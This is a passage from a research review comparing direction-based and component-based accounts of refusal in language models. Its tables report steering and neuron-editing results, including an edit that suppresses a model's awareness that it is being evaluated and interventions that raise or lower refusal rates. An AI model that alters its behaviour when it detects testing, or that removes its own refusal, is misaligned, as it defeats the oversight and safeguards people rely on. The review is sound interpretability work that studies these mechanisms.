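The direction account offers an explanation, which is that these neurons also write along the refusal direction. Fixing a set of neurons changes an MLP's output by

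Δ = Σⱼ (mⱼ − aⱼ)wⱼ

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, mⱼ the value that replaces it, and wⱼ its output vector. To test the explanation, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues repeated the edit but left out the part of Δ along the refusal direction of that layer:

Δ′ = Δ − r(r·Δ)

The neurons, prompts and all other changes are the same, so any difference in refusal comes from the one direction that differs in each layer and its later effects. With 10,000 neurons, this difference raised the refusal rate from 54.0% to 57.3%.

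| Neurons fixed | Change in refusal rate | Share due to the refusal direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | 51% | 0–97% |
| 10,000 | −5.7 points | 57% | 35–83% |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | 48% | 31–64% |

About half of the side effect is a lot for one direction out of 5,120 to explain. A random direction would contain, on average, only 1/5,120 of the squared length of Δ, so preserving it should make almost no difference. The directions came from a separate comparison of requests the model usually refused with ones it usually answered, although some of these requests came from the same benchmark as the test.

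The neurons' weights also gave some indication of the side effect. Neurons in the top 0.1% of their layer for alignment with the refusal direction were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. But only 111 of the 30,000 neurons in the largest set were this closely aligned. The average alignment was barely above that of random neurons, so inspecting a typical neuron in the set would not have helped predict the side effect.

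The other half of the side effect is harder to explain. The loss of the written remarks accounts for at most 4–10% of the total. The remaining 39–47% could come from weaker evaluation awareness that the model doesn't write down, or from refusal signals that a difference-in-means direction doesn't capture. The direction account therefore correctly predicted only part of the effect of editing components.

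The same study also compared neurons with a direction as ways to reduce evaluation awareness. On a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction at six layers or fixed 10,000 neurons:

| Intervention | Refusal rate | Reasoning with remarks about testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| Subtracting the direction | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| Fixing 10,000 neurons | 22.3% | 1.5% |

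The neuron edit was far better at removing the remarks, with almost the same side effect on refusals. This favours components for a selective edit, but the two methods also used different data. The direction was derived from 16 pairs of short prompts such as "You are currently being deployed:", and the neurons were identified from the model's own reasoning. Fixing up to 30,000 neurons caused no large decline in science, mathematics or instruction following.

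### Choosing heads to steer

Component measurements can also help an experimenter decide where to apply a direction. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each attention head contributes to the difference between contrasting replies, such as a refusal and an answer. They measured this over whole replies instead of a single token, then steered the highest-ranked heads.

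The team compared five ways to rank heads: exact patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, removing heads, linear probes and random choice. For each ranking, they tested 12 fractions of the heads, from 1% to 100%, at 10 strengths each. The number of heads and the nominal strength were therefore the same across rankings, but the size of the change in the residual stream could still differ. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance, so that gibberish did not count as refusal.

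The table gives average success rates over all 120 combinations. The two refusal rows show results for inducing refusal with difference-in-means vectors. The last row averages over three models, three kinds of steering vector and three tasks (inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and writing in verse).

| Setting | Patching, either version | Removing heads | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
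| Refusal, OLMo 13B | 55% | 41% | 58% | 28% |
| Refusal, SOLAR 10.7B | 23–24% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| All settings | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |

Patching was better than random choice for refusal in both models, so knowledge of components helped predict where steering would work. In OLMo, however, probes did slightly better, even though a probe shows only that information can be read from a head.

Across all settings, steering heads whose removal had a large effect worked no better than steering random heads. The heads a behaviour needs are apparently not always the ones through which it is easiest to control. Redundancy could explain this, since a head may be a good place to add a signal even if other heads can replace it after ablation. This mismatch makes it harder to predict the effects of steering from ablation scores.

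On some models and tasks, steering all heads at once worked as well as steering a selected few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore accept that careful localisation may be unnecessary for a simple contrast such as refusing or answering. They expect localisation to matter more for narrower goals or for changing several behaviours at once.

A similar question arose earlier in research on factual knowledge, where Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that finding where a model recalls a fact does not identify where to edit the model to change that fact. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues consider their own results stronger evidence for localisation because patching improved the choice of a small set of heads. But the two findings concern different tasks and interventions, so steering refusal could benefit from localisation even if editing facts does not.

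Studies of other behaviours also combine the two accounts. *COMPASS* (2026) first finds a direction that separates a model's correct reasoning attempts from its incorrect ones, then looks for the attention heads that carry it to the output. It reports that few heads have a causal effect, although many more encode correctness. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering attention heads reduced the rate at which models abandoned correct answers under pressure. Steering MLPs worked less well and was sometimes worse than no steering.

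### Steering units smaller than a head

A head or MLP has many coordinates, and steering all of them together may mix useful changes with harmful ones. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, choose individual coordinates instead. If a weight matrix W reads an activation x, its output is

Wx = Σᵢ xᵢW₍ᵢ₎

where W₍ᵢ₎ is column i of the matrix, so changing the coordinate xᵢ changes how much of that column the model writes.

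One steering method scores each coordinate by how consistently its value differs between good replies and matched bad ones. A coordinate that is higher for the good reply in 90% of pairs, or lower in 90%, scores 0.9. The method selects at most 100 coordinates and multiplies each by a factor that depends on its score, strengthening those that are higher for good replies and weakening the others. In one head of Llama-2-7b-chat, steering a single coordinate raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for a strong method that steers the whole head. That coordinate was the best of about 32 tested, so its lead may be partly luck.

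The main results for Gemma-2-9B compare directions, SAE features, heads and single coordinates on five tests of common sense and mathematics.

| What the method steers | Values changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 78.2% |
| Stream, with a vector of activation differences | 3,584 | 81.1% |
| Stream, with a vector built from SAE features | 3,584 | 81.9% |
| Selected heads | 256 per head | 82.1% |
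| Selected MLP coordinates | At most 100 | 84.0% |

The choice of coordinates mattered, because random ones gave only 79.1%. But the method also differs from the others by scaling each activation in proportion to its current value. When Feng, Li and colleagues added a fixed amount to each selected coordinate instead, accuracy fell to 82.1%, the same as for whole heads, so much of the apparent advantage of smaller units came from the scaling.

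These experiments did not test refusal. The closest task was reducing toxic text, where a coordinate method performed best in Llama 2 and Qwen3. In Gemma, all the methods scored between 98.8% and 99.3%, with the SAE method slightly ahead. Selecting only helpful coordinates could reduce the side effects of refusal steering, but these results can't establish that.

SAE features have been more useful for predicting how a model refuses than how often. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, raising 250 features for content-safety language made Gemma-2-9B refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions. Raising 250 features for talk about the model itself made it refuse 7 of 50, while random features of matched strength produced no refusals in 150 attempts. When asked about learning Spanish, the model warned that languages are "potentially dangerous" with the content-safety features raised, and replied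 that a language model can't personally learn with the self-description features raised. Adding a refusal direction to the same model can make it refuse nearly all harmless requests, but the prompts and the sizes of the changes differ too much to compare the strength of the two methods fairly.

### Where each account does better

None of the four larger studies meets all the conditions for a fair test.

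| Study | Forecast made beforehand | Size of change matched | Both directions | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | Choice of layers and heads, but not the explanations | No | Yes | Over-refusal and general knowledge |
| Feng, Minegishi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, except along r | Only less refusal | General abilities |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Ranking of heads | Number of heads and nominal strength | Only more refusal | Fluency and relevance |
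| Feng, Li and colleagues | Choice of coordinates | No | Refusal not tested | Text quality |

The direction account better predicts which interventions change whether a model refuses. Adding or removing r had the expected effect in many models. After Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated connections, restoring only the projection on r recovered most of the lost refusal signal. Predictions based on components have often failed, as they did for the six heads that Llama 2 could refuse without in 2023 and for the steered heads in Gemma. The direction account can also fail, because a compliant persona can stop late layers from turning a strong refusal signal into a refusal.

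Neither account alone reliably predicts the effect of removing or fixing particular components. Patching scores can overstate the effect of these interventions when components interact or replace one another. The refusal direction explained about half of the neuron edit's effect on refusal in QwQ-32B, which is useful for anticipating side effects but leaves a large error.

Component measurements help in choosing where to steer, because the direction r alone does not identify the heads that will pass it on. Patching improved the choice of heads, and the circuit that Cheng and colleagues found with one steering vector also carried the effects of other vectors. For choosing layers, however, the size of the direction was a better guide than patching in most of the Gemma and Qwen comparisons.

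Neurons and features predict changes in the wording of a refusal more specifically than a general refusal direction does. Zeroing 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the format of most refusals without making the model provide harmful help, and the two feature sets in Gemma produced different reasons for refusing. Directions taken from different categories of refusal can also influence the stated reason, so the advantage of neurons and features is that their predictions are more detailed.

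Neither account clearly leads to interventions with fewer side effects. Strengthening detection and refusal heads usually made models refuse more harmless requests, and so did adding any of the 11 category directions. Developers would need a comparison of the two interventions at an equal gain in refusals of harmful requests, but nobody has made one.

Steering could control refusal well without showing how ordinary refusals arise because, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, it can act on an activation that ordinary inputs never change. A fair test of the two accounts should therefore include both steering and patches between ordinary runs. For example, an experimenter could patch in heads from harmful runs and compare the refusal rate with the rate after adding an equal amount of r directly.
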